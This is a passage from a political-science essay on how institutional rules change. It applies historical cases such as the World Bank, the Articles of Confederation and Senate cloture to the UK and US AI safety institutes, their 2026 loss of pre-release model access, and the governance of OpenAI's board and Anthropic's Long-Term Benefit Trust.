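The World Bank fits this view less well than it did. Its members have been trying to reform their shareholdings since 2008, yet Vestergaard and Wade (2025), in *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank*, find China, India and Indonesia still markedly underrepresented. One reason is a founding rule that lets each member keep its percentage whenever the Bank issues new shares. A country with 4% of the old shares can insist on buying 4% of the new ones, so real change is almost impossible without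 near-unanimous agreement, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Why the World Bank's Governance Reform Is Stuck* (2025). The Development Committee (2026), a ministerial forum of the Bank and the International Monetary Fund, was still comparing simulations of ways to reduce the misalignment in shareholdings.

So a good outside option may be necessary for change but not enough. Japan's alliance with the countries whose relative weight it reduced, and China's rivalry with them, may explain part of the difference. China also used its outside options. It led the founding of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015 and could lend abroad on its own. Lipscy compares only two institutions and can't separate the effect of their subject matter from that of their other differences. But it is hard to explain Japan's experience by the voting rules, since both institutions had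 the same ones.

Power also changed an amendment rule directly at the World Bank. The Bank's charter originally required 80% of the votes for an amendment, which gave the United States a veto while it held more than 20%. As the US share was falling below that level, members raised the requirement to 85%, with effect from 1989, which let the United States give up votes without losing its veto.

### Thirteen states and a unanimity rule

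The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, took effect in 1781. They gave Congress no power to tax, and any amendment needed the consent of Congress and all thirteen state legislatures. Congress had war debts to pay, so it asked the states to let it collect a 5% duty on imports. Rhode Island refused in 1782, and Virginia then withdrew its consent. Congress tried again in 1783 with a duty limited to 25 years, but this time New York held out, and by 1786 it had agreed only on conditions that Congress would not accept.

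James Madison complained in *The Federalist* that a majority in a state with one sixtieth of the American people had blocked what the other twelve states wanted. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that the Articles of Confederation were never amended.

In 1787 Congress called a convention to revise the Articles of Confederation, but Rhode Island sent no delegates. The delegates who came wrote a new constitution instead, which would take effect among the states that ratified it once nine had done so. They also sent it to specially elected conventions, bypassing the state legislatures that would have lost power under it.

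Under the Articles, a single state could block change for all thirteen, but the new procedure let nine states go ahead without the rest. New Hampshire became the ninth to ratify in June 1788, and Virginia and New York, which the union could hardly have done without, followed within five weeks. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, when it ratified by 34 votes to 32 after the US Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

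This is probably the best historical case for the view that rules follow power. The text required unanimity, but most of the states wanted something else and went around it. They could do so because nine or ten states made a workable union without the rest, and a small state had poor prospects on its own. The delegates secured the consent they still needed by giving the small states equal votes in the Senate. The general amendment rule no longer required unanimity, but no state could lose its equal vote without agreeing to it, because the bargain depended on that protection.

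The case also gives the hardening view some support. The old rule stopped two serious attempts at reform over about five years, and members escaped it only by replacing the whole system of government. The rule was also young, and the Confederation had few officials and weak habits of cooperation, so members had little invested in keeping it. A body with forty years of staff and procedures might be harder to abandon.

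Shepsle notes that many delegates wanted an amendment procedure that was easier than requiring unanimity but still hard to exploit. They settled on approval by two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states.

### Does a strict amendment rule reduce amendments?

If written rules hold, constitutions that are formally harder to change should change less often. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton tested this statistically on national constitutions in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014). They compared the amendment rule with "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amending a constitution is desirable, whatever the particular proposal. Nobody can observe these attitudes directly, so they used the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy. That rate was a better predictor of how often the country amended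 its present constitution than the amendment rule was.

Ranking constitutions by how hard they are to amend can reveal little about how often they are amended. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* describes a study that places Germany and Japan in the group with the hardest constitutions to amend. Germany has amended its constitution more than sixty times since 1949, while Japan has not amended its own since 1947.

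The result is evidence against the view that a strict procedure alone can keep a text from changing. It also gives little support to the power view, because a habit that outlasts the constitution under which it formed looks like path dependence in attitudes.

The measure of culture may also partly reflect the effect of an earlier rule. It gives the United States no culture of amendment in 1789 because the country had never amended the Articles, but states had tried to amend them and the unanimity rule had stopped them. The measure was also a poor predictor in the American case, since the new constitution gained ten amendments by the end of 1791.

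Past amendment rates may also reflect how much a country's parties disagree. *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* builds on an argument from veto-player theory that amendments are more frequent and more significant when the actors' preferences are similar. If the same parties disagree under two successive constitutions, both will have few amendments, regardless of attitudes toward amendment in general.

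The voting threshold in an oversight body's amendment clause is therefore a poor predictor, on its own, of how readily the body will change its rules. A new international organisation has no previous constitution from which to estimate this, but its members' conduct in similar bodies may give some indication.

### The cost of going around a rule

Defenders of the hardening view can accept nearly all of these cases and reply that going around a rule is difficult, so members put it off for a long time. In 1806, the US Senate tidied its rules and, possibly by accident, deleted the motion that let a majority end a debate. After that, as Shepsle recounts, one senator could keep any debate open. The Senate adopted a way to close debate only in 1917, after a small group blocked a proposal to arm merchant ships against German attacks and caused a public outcry. Majorities could have broken the rule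 at any time in those 111 years. From 1949, reformers proposed a further change at the start of almost every Congress, but for decades they failed to get the votes to end debate on it.

A crisis can make delay do more harm than breaking the rules, but it is an unreliable route to reform because it may come late or not at all. For a body that tests AI models, the crisis might be the accident that members created the body to prevent.

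A powerful state can also lose more by leaving than it expects. In 1984 the United States was the largest contributor to UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific organisation, where each country has one vote. It asked for a rule that decisions must have the support of the main contributors. The other members refused, and the voting rule stayed in place after the United States withdrew. An American official had predicted that the threat of withdrawal would speed up reform, but Lipscy dates serious reform to 1999, and the United States stayed away for nearly twenty years.

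Getting around or changing the rules is not always so hard. The American request that interrupted British testing in September 2026 didn't require breaking a rule. A rival AI organisation could make it easier for states to leave if it would accept them. Rules can also change without a war or a walkout, as when European standards organisations altered their procedure in 2025 because their AI standards were running late.

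## The view that rules stay while their effects change: the AI safety institutes

An institution can change a great deal without anyone amending its rules, breaking them or leaving. In the 2000s, several scholars worked out how this happens, among them the political scientists Kathleen Thelen and Jacob Hacker and the sociologists Wolfgang Streeck and James Mahoney. They were partly answering the hardening view, which implied that institutions stay much the same for decades and then change suddenly in a crisis. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Streeck and Thelen argued that rich countries had moved a long way towards freer markets through small steps, many of which left the old laws in place.

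### Drift, layering and conversion

The US federal minimum wage is an example of drift, in which circumstances change and a rule does not. From July 2009 it stayed at $7.25 an hour, because it rises only when Congress votes to raise it. By mid-2025 inflation had cut its purchasing power by about a third. Employers who disliked the minimum wage only needed Congress to do nothing, not to repeal it. Hacker made a broader argument of this kind in 2004, that most American social programmes had survived attempts to cut them but covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced, as jobs became less secure and employers cut back on health insurance and pensions.

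American pensions are an example of layering, the addition of new rules beside old ones. The United States kept its public pension, Social Security, and from the 1970s Congress also gave tax breaks to private retirement accounts. The sponsors of those accounts did not have to defeat the public pension's many defenders. Over time, though, people with large private savings may have less reason to care how generous the public pension is.

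Thelen's best-known example of conversion, in which people put an old rule to a new use, is an 1897 German law that gave craftsmen's associations control over apprenticeships. The government meant the law to strengthen small independent craftsmen as a conservative counterweight to the labour movement. But the training system that grew out of it later supplied skilled workers to large industrial firms, and the trade unions helped run it.

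Each process would have a different result in a body whose founding text nobody ever amends. Under drift, the body would do the same things as before but have less effect on the problem, and those who like this result would block updates instead of proposing repeal. Under layering, new agreements, laws and agencies would be added alongside the body and gradually take over the important work. Under conversion, the staff would start doing different work under the same text, most likely after a change of government.

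In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen tried to explain when to expect each process. They argued that it depends on whether defenders of the existing rule can block a formal change, and on how much room the rule leaves for interpretation and uneven enforcement.

| | Rule leaves little room | Rule leaves much room |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block a change | Layering | Drift |
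| Defenders cannot block a change | Displacement | Conversion |

Displacement means openly replacing a rule with a new one. The reasoning behind the table is that people who can't remove a rule will add to it if it is precise, but can let it lapse in practice if it is loose. If nobody can defend a loose rule, whoever is in charge can reinterpret it.

Almost any history will fit one of the theory's four labels afterwards, so the theory is more useful when applied to a particular rule before the outcome is known. For a safety institute inside a ministry, this means considering its remit and its access to AI models separately. The theory predicts conversion for the remit, because a minister can usually rewrite it alone. It predicts drift for access, because a legal right to obtain models would need legislation, which companies and cautious ministers can hold up, and a voluntary arrangement leaves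 a lot of room for uneven compliance.

### The British institute

Rishi Sunak's government created the AI Safety Institute from a temporary taskforce in November 2023 and placed it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament set out its purpose or powers. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department announced a new team to study criminal misuse of AI and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

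That looks like a mild case of conversion. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said security had been its focus from the start, and the institute kept testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The ease of the change is more significant than its size, because a minister made it by announcement, without a vote.

The rule on access has been much harder to change. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 Kyle said that a bill within the next year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute independence from ministers. Two years later, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute still depended on the companies' goodwill.

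In 2023 the companies were keen to show governments that they were responsible, and the US government was setting up its own institute to work alongside the British one. By 2026 the US government was treating the most capable models as a matter of national security and taking a direct interest in who saw them first. Drift in this case meant that an arrangement that depended on goodwill had become less reliable although nobody had altered it.

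In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was also preparing amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would tighten the duty of companies running critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). This is layering, because the amendments would put a legal duty on companies that use AI and leave developers' relationship with the institute unchanged.

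Cavanaugh and Camilleri would respond to the loss of reliable access by having the institute also help British firms that check AI systems for customers. Part of that help would build on Inspect, the institute's free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. They accept that this would go beyond the institute's present remit and need a deliberate political decision. If ministers agreed, they would be using conversion to make up for drift.

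### The interruption of 2026

The White House had begun to intervene in model releases before September. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

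In early September, Anthropic did not give the British institute its new Mythos 5.1 model. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

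The White House's role in this became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government test new models first. An official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The White House was then weighing the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

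It is less clear which models the request affected. Mythos 5.1 is the only one that several accounts name as withheld. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) interprets the request as also covering Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But the companies had launched those three models on 22 September, so if the institute missed them, it mainly lost the chance to find problems before the launch. OpenAI declined to comment, and it is uncertain whether the company withheld anything.

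On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's summary of that report, Britain regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied privately. The Straits Times reported that neither the White House nor the two companies that had received the request immediately answered Reuters' questions about the change.

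The usual figure of 17 days for the interruption is the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and is probably too low. On 9 September, 32 days before the Telegraph's story, journalists were already reporting that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1. A body meant to test models before release can miss a release if it is delayed by a month.

The episode suggests that voluntary access needs the consent of at least two parties outside Britain, the company and its home government. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing models, but Politico described a request, which was apparently enough for Anthropic. An American developer has far more to lose by offending the US government than by disappointing the British one. Britain regained access by persuading the US government, but it gained no right of access to the next model.

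This fits the definition of drift, because American policy changed while the British arrangement didn't. But drift is usually slow and in one direction, whereas this change came within weeks and then reversed.

### The US institute

The US Department of Commerce set up the American AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and standards. The institute was to help carry out President Biden's executive order on AI, signed a few days earlier. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived because the order had assigned tasks to the department but had not created the institute.

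In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept its voluntary testing for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its new duties were to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against what Lutnick's department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. This was a clearer case of conversion than the British one, because an institute that the Biden administration had set up to promote AI safety now also had to defend American companies against other countries' rules.

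The institute kept working with developers after its name changed. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the centre announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said that updated versions of the first two were still in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The administration that had taken the word "safety" out of the name ended up with testing agreements with more companies than its predecessor had, so conversion can evidently be reversed as easily as it is carried out.

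Congress has tried to authorise the institute in law. In 2024 committees in both houses advanced bills to do so, but the texts were fairly different, as FedScoop reported, and neither was enacted. In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and four colleagues introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. The House science committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called the new amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. The committee also added a duty to assess trends in autonomous AI research,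 according to a summary by House Science Committee Republicans.

If the bill hasn't passed both houses by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Until such a bill becomes law, the centre depends on the Commerce Department's general authority and on annual funding. A later commerce secretary could rename, redirect or close it without asking Congress to repeal anything.

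Obernolte has also worked with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader bill. It would require large developers to hire licensed outside auditors and give them enough access to company materials to check that the developers follow their own safety frameworks. The centre would certify the auditors and receive their reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The bill would thus add compulsory audits to the voluntary agreements, but it would not give the centre's own staff a right to test models. The commerce secretary would appoint the centre's director, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A statute can therefore make a body harder to abolish and still let the government of the day control its direction, which is one reason some people propose insulating oversight bodies from politics.

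### The international network

In November 2024 the national institutes formed a network with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Their mission statement, issued at their first meeting, in San Francisco, commits them to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at different stages of development. It has no voting rule or amendment procedure.

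The lack of a voting rule matters less than it would in a body that issues binding decisions. Members who dislike a proposed joint test of an AI model can stay out, so no vote is needed. Members do have to agree on anything issued in the name of all ten, which in practice probably gives each a veto. Scharpf found the same habit of seeking everyone's agreement in small groups of governments whose formal rules allowed majority votes.

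In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The new name describes the network's methods but not its purpose, which makes it easier for governments with different views about AI risk to stay in. The order of events suggests that the network followed two of its most influential members, as the power view would predict, but it doesn't prove that either demanded the change.

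A network this loose can do little to help a member that loses access to models. Britain and the United States both belonged to it in September 2026, but its mission statement gives no member a right to see models that another member has tested. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 refers to the network but doesn't add such a right.

### Fragile institutes and a durable arrangement

A simpler reading of these histories could be that the institutes are too informal to lock anything in, and that their fragility is the real danger. Informality let Britain and the United States set up their institutes within months, when legislators had barely begun to discuss advanced AI. It also let ministers change the institutes' names and priorities at will, and let the White House interrupt British testing without a new law.

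Informality also had advantages. A British statute in 2023 would probably have defined the models it covered by the computing power used to train them, as parts of Biden's order did, and Parliament would have had to keep updating the definition. Without a statute, the institute could change its tests whenever the models changed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, and with attracting technical staff to government despite paying less than private companies. A new regulator with legal powers might have spent much of its first two years writing procedures and answering lawsuits.

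The fragility reading is persuasive about the institutes themselves, but it explains less well why the terms on which they get access to models have survived changes of government in both countries. The institutes can be fragile while these terms persist because a minister can redirect an institute quickly but needs Parliament to give it a legal right to access.

Voluntary testing may have lasted partly because it worked. While the companies cooperated, a government with a crowded legislative programme had little reason to spend time on compulsory powers, and a bill might have damaged its good relations with them. When cooperation failed in September 2026, ministers had a good reason to legislate, but lobbying Washington was faster. If every interruption ends the same way, each will strengthen the case for a law only briefly.

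### Voluntary access and the four tests

The British arrangement comes closer to passing the stability test than any of the other three tests for an unintended equilibrium. It has lasted three years under three prime ministers, and testing resumed in October 2026 on the same voluntary basis. Surviving a serious attempt at reform would be better evidence of stability, but no government has yet put a bill to change the arrangement before Parliament.

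Most of the parties probably don't want a different arrangement. Labour has had a large majority in the House of Commons since July 2024 and could have passed a law. It didn't, which suggests that ministers preferred the existing arrangement to the likely consequences of changing it, such as a dispute with Washington or companies launching their models later in Britain than elsewhere. Narayan planned to say in October 2026 that the leading developers could not be left to regulate themselves, but the amendments that went with the speech gave the institute no right to models. The companies would lose their power to refuse if the arrangement became compulsory.

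The founders also deliberately made access voluntary. In his October 2023 speech announcing the institute, Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". His ministers must have known that a company could refuse. They probably did not expect a friendly government to interfere, since Britain and the United States signed an agreement in April 2024 to cooperate on testing, and their institutes later tested several models jointly. The US government's ability to block British tests is therefore more likely to have been unintended than the institute's dependence on the companies.

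It is also uncertain whether the lack of legal power caused the interruption. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose AI models to evaluate them, with enforcement due to start in August 2026. But the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. A British law written the same way would probably not have covered that model in September 2026, even if Parliament had passed it in 2023.

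## The view that some rules should be hard to change

No law protects the British and American testing institutes from the ministers who run them. Founders who worry about this can entrench some of a body's rules, so that people who later want to weaken it lack the votes or the legal power. The main argument for entrenchment is that it lets founders make promises others can believe.

### Why a promise is not enough

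The social theorist Jon Elster made a case for self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He knows the song will change what he wants, so a resolution to stay on course would be useless. He therefore has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any order to release him.

In politics, a promise can fail even if nobody's wishes change, because the incentive to keep it disappears once the other side has acted. Suppose a king wants to borrow 100 for a war that is worth 150 to him, and promises to repay 110. If he keeps his word, he gains 40 and the lenders gain 10. But once he has the money, defaulting saves him 110 and costs him, say, 60 in lost credit. The lenders can work this out, so they refuse to lend, and he loses the 40. A more solemn promise wouldn't help, because defaulting would still save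 him more than it costs. But if he needs the consent of a parliament full of lenders to default, they can lend safely, and he benefits from having less power because he can now get the loan.

Douglass North and Barry Weingast used this reasoning to explain English public finance in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). Charles II stopped paying many of his creditors in 1672. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and watched spending, and kings later lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government borrowed long-term at 14% in 1693 and at 3% by the late 1730s.

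The timing fits the theory imperfectly, since borrowing costs stayed high for many years after 1688. The political scientist David Stasavage later argued that the government's credit was better when Parliament was controlled by the Whigs, who had closer ties to lenders. Parliament's veto seems to have reassured lenders most when the people holding it had their own reasons to use it.

An AI body can face the king's problem. Suppose a company will show its unreleased models to a body run by five governments only if they agree not to share what they learn with its competitors. Each government has a 30% chance of later wanting to drop that rule to help its own companies, independently of the others. The chance that enough governments will want to drop it is 16% under simple majority, 3% under a four-fifths rule and 0.2% under unanimity. If the company has a veto, the rule is safe as long as the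 governments respect that veto.

A supermajority requirement helps because more members have to give in to temptation at the same time. It helps much less if one event, such as a trade war, tempts them all.

### Elster's second thoughts

Elster retreated from part of this argument in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He had come to think that people who write constitutions are mostly trying to bind others, such as rivals or later generations. (Opponents of a body also sometimes write its rules to weaken it.) Nobody can justify such a rule as self-restraint, because the people it binds never agreed to it.

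He also doubted that constitutions can bind their makers at all, because a society has nobody outside it to enforce the constraints, as Ulysses's crew did by keeping him tied to the mast. Shepsle raised the same problem about self-governing groups.

The best answer is that the enforcer can be inside the society if it has the means and a reason to act. By 1689 Parliament had removed two kings in forty years, so their successors had good reason to take its vetoes seriously. For an AI oversight body, this means asking who would defend an entrenched rule against a government or company that wanted to break it, and what they could do.

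### Two proposals from 2026

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose committees with the power to stop military uses of AI research. They argue that ethics reviews achieve little because the reviewers can't refuse anything, and because if only one university turns down military money, a competitor takes it. Their committees could block the transfer or deployment of research on grounds fixed in advance, such as its use in autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The committees are not supposed to restrict research or publication, although one of the sample grant conditions requires review before publication.

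Sahoo and colleagues want the communities most exposed to military AI to hold veto power directly. However, their sample charter for a university committee has eight voting members: three researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. Blocking a project takes five votes, so the two community representatives would need three allies, and any four members can let a project through.

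The proposal's best support comes from nuclear inspections, ethics boards for medical research, and export licensing, which show that binding refusal can work. But governments back all of these with law, while much of the new scheme would depend on universities rewriting their own contracts. The paper's mathematical model adds little, because it assumes that a veto makes 100% of responsibility enforceable, up from about 13% in a chain of six actors.

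In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) would instead protect a body's money. He proposes a research institute, independent of governments and universities, where about fourteen resident scholars would study which methods of AI governance are effective. AI companies could give it $250 million that they could never take back. Its $12 million annual budget would be 4.8% of that sum. Donors would have no board seats or veto, and the trustees' appointments would be staggered so that nobody could replace them all at once.

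Wallsten's reasons include the changes at the British and American institutes and Oxford University's closure of its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. His institute would not need access to AI models, so companies couldn't punish it by withholding access. But it would only publish analysis, which companies could ignore.

He accepts that the founders' choice of board would shape the institute more than any later declaration of independence. He also thinks somebody should redesign or abandon the institute if its research has not influenced any decision after five years. That would be hard to enforce, because the trustees would still have the money whatever outside reviewers concluded.

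### OpenAI's board

The best-known test of a protected power at an AI company came at OpenAI. From 2019 a nonprofit controlled the company's commercial arm. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive. Investors could not vote the directors out, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat.

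On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Many also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned as chief executive within a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after a law firm's review found that the directors had acted within their powers but that his conduct had not required his removal.

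The directors could dismiss a chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. The staff sided with the person the board was meant to restrain, whereas Elster's example of Ulysses depends on a crew that keeps him tied to the mast. The board had also given its staff very little explanation, so directors with a well-documented safety concern might have kept more of the staff. Two of the directors who lost their seats, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were less hopeful, writing in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.

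The nonprofit's control held up better against a later challenge. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left the nonprofit with shares in the business but no control over it. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. Unlike the directors in 2023, these officials did not depend on OpenAI's staff or investors, and they could have gone to court.

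OpenAI completed its reorganisation on 28 October 2025. The commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission, and a Foundation committee can halt a model's release.

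The Foundation kept control, but the old limit on investors' profits disappeared. At first, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders put a similar power outside the company's board. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Their special Class T shares let them elect and remove a growing number of directors, reaching a majority within four years. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with the company, as Anthropic has since explained. The newest trustee is the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

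The trust's published terms allow it to be changed in three ways. The trustees can agree on a change with the board or with the other stockholders, or a large enough supermajority of stockholders can make one without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections over time while the stakes grew. The company called the trust an experiment, and the terms are a sensible compromise for an experiment because they make correction easiest at the start.

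The description doesn't give the size of the supermajority. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found no provision in the company's certificate of incorporation, as it stood in early October 2026, for overriding the trust. The power is presumably in the trust agreement, which was not public, so outsiders couldn't tell how hard the trust would be to remove.

According to loops, the board's seven seats were divided as follows on 7 October 2026.

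| Elected by | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred shareholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |

Narasimhan's appointment had given directors chosen by the trust a majority of the board, as Anthropic announced at the time. Then Jay Kreps resigned in May, leaving them with three of the six remaining directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. For more than four months, the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to because it had not filled its own vacant seat.

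The trust's influence also depends on the directors it picks. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but the 2023 terms entitle it only to advance notice of certain major actions, so it would presumably have to stop decisions through its directors.

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust would still elect most of the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on some other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

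Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, a coalition like the one that defeated OpenAI's board by threatening to leave could defeat Anthropic's trust by voting. The arrangement would protect the mission from outside investors much better than from the people who run the company. This is close to what Elster came to expect of founders, although these founders gave up the right to choose most of the board. The trust has not yet had a public confrontation like OpenAI's, so its strength in a crisis is unknown.

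### Protected mistakes and untrustworthy heirs

Making a rule hard to change impedes good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose the five governments in the confidentiality example have made a mistake in their founding rules, and each has a 70% chance of recognising it. The chance that enough of them vote to correct it is 84% under simple majority, 53% under a four-fifths rule and 17% under unanimity. Moving from simple majority to four-fifths cuts the risk of a bad change by 13 percentage points, but it also cuts the chance of a needed correction by 31 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the founders are to have made a mistake, and on how much harm a bad change or an uncorrected mistake would do.

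Founders can also entrench something that was wrong from the start. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and it did not allow that rule to be amended until then.

Founders also cannot choose everyone who will later control what they protect. Henry Ford II left the board of the Ford Foundation in 1976, complaining that the foundation had too little regard for capitalism even though capitalist profits had built it. The family could not take the money back. Wallsten's institute would face the same risk, because an irrevocable endowment would keep paying for whatever later trustees wanted to study.

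Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models a more dangerous inheritance. He studies governments that use AI to make administrative decisions, but some of his reasoning also applies to bodies that oversee AI companies. To make such decisions defensible, a government sets standard criteria and keeps records, which help to expose officials who break the law. A later government with worse intentions inherits the same system and can submit different versions of an abusive measure until it learns what passes.

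The danger grows with the number of attempts. If 2% of attempts produce a damaging measure that passes review, and half of those measures last long enough to matter, each attempt has a 1% chance of success. With twenty attempts at each of ten decision points, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Allowing only two attempts at each point would reduce it to 18%. If courts worked fast enough that only a tenth of the damaging measures lasted that long, instead of half, the chance would be 33%, even with all 200 attempts.

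In Peterson's model, adding more procedure can be useful at first and harmful later. Early rules and records deter blatant abuse. Once they have done that, further standardisation deters little more but still makes the review easier for insiders to predict. A later, well-meaning government may undo only part of the system, because rebuilding it costs too much.

A testing body could have this problem if its founders entrenched an exact list of tests. Leaders who wanted to favour a company could learn how to get a dangerous model through every test on the list, and the amendment rule would stop others from adding a new test.

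Peterson's argument is theoretical, and he offers no data on how often this happens. He also concedes that the harmful effect can disappear if more detailed rules remove ambiguous cases quickly enough. He does not recommend giving up records or review. He would limit how many versions political leaders can submit, separate the people who evaluate measures from those who carry them out, and make it quicker to reverse abuses. A hostile successor would want to abolish these safeguards first, so his argument against entrenching detailed procedures also supports entrenching the safeguards.

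Sahoo and colleagues argue that narrow grounds for a veto, public reasons, appeals and yearly review would limit what a captured veto committee could do. A committee that can only block also has less scope for abuse than one that can give orders, although blocking can be dangerous when the existing policy is unsafe. They also argue that the alternative to such committees is no constraint on military AI at all. This argument is weaker, because export controls, which they count as a partial success, already restrict some transfers.

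Anthropic's filing also requires directors to follow the company's public-benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtains the Class T shares, KSL reports. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty to balance profit against public benefit, so members of the public harmed by a reckless decision could not sue to enforce it.

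The case for entrenching a rule is strongest when founders can foresee a temptation and are unlikely to change their minds about resisting it. A government will probably always be tempted to hide a bad test result for a company it favours, so a rule that safety findings must be published is a good one to entrench. The case is much weaker for a list of dangerous capabilities or a computing-power threshold, because founders should expect to learn that they chose the wrong ones.

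## Do voting rules change results by themselves?

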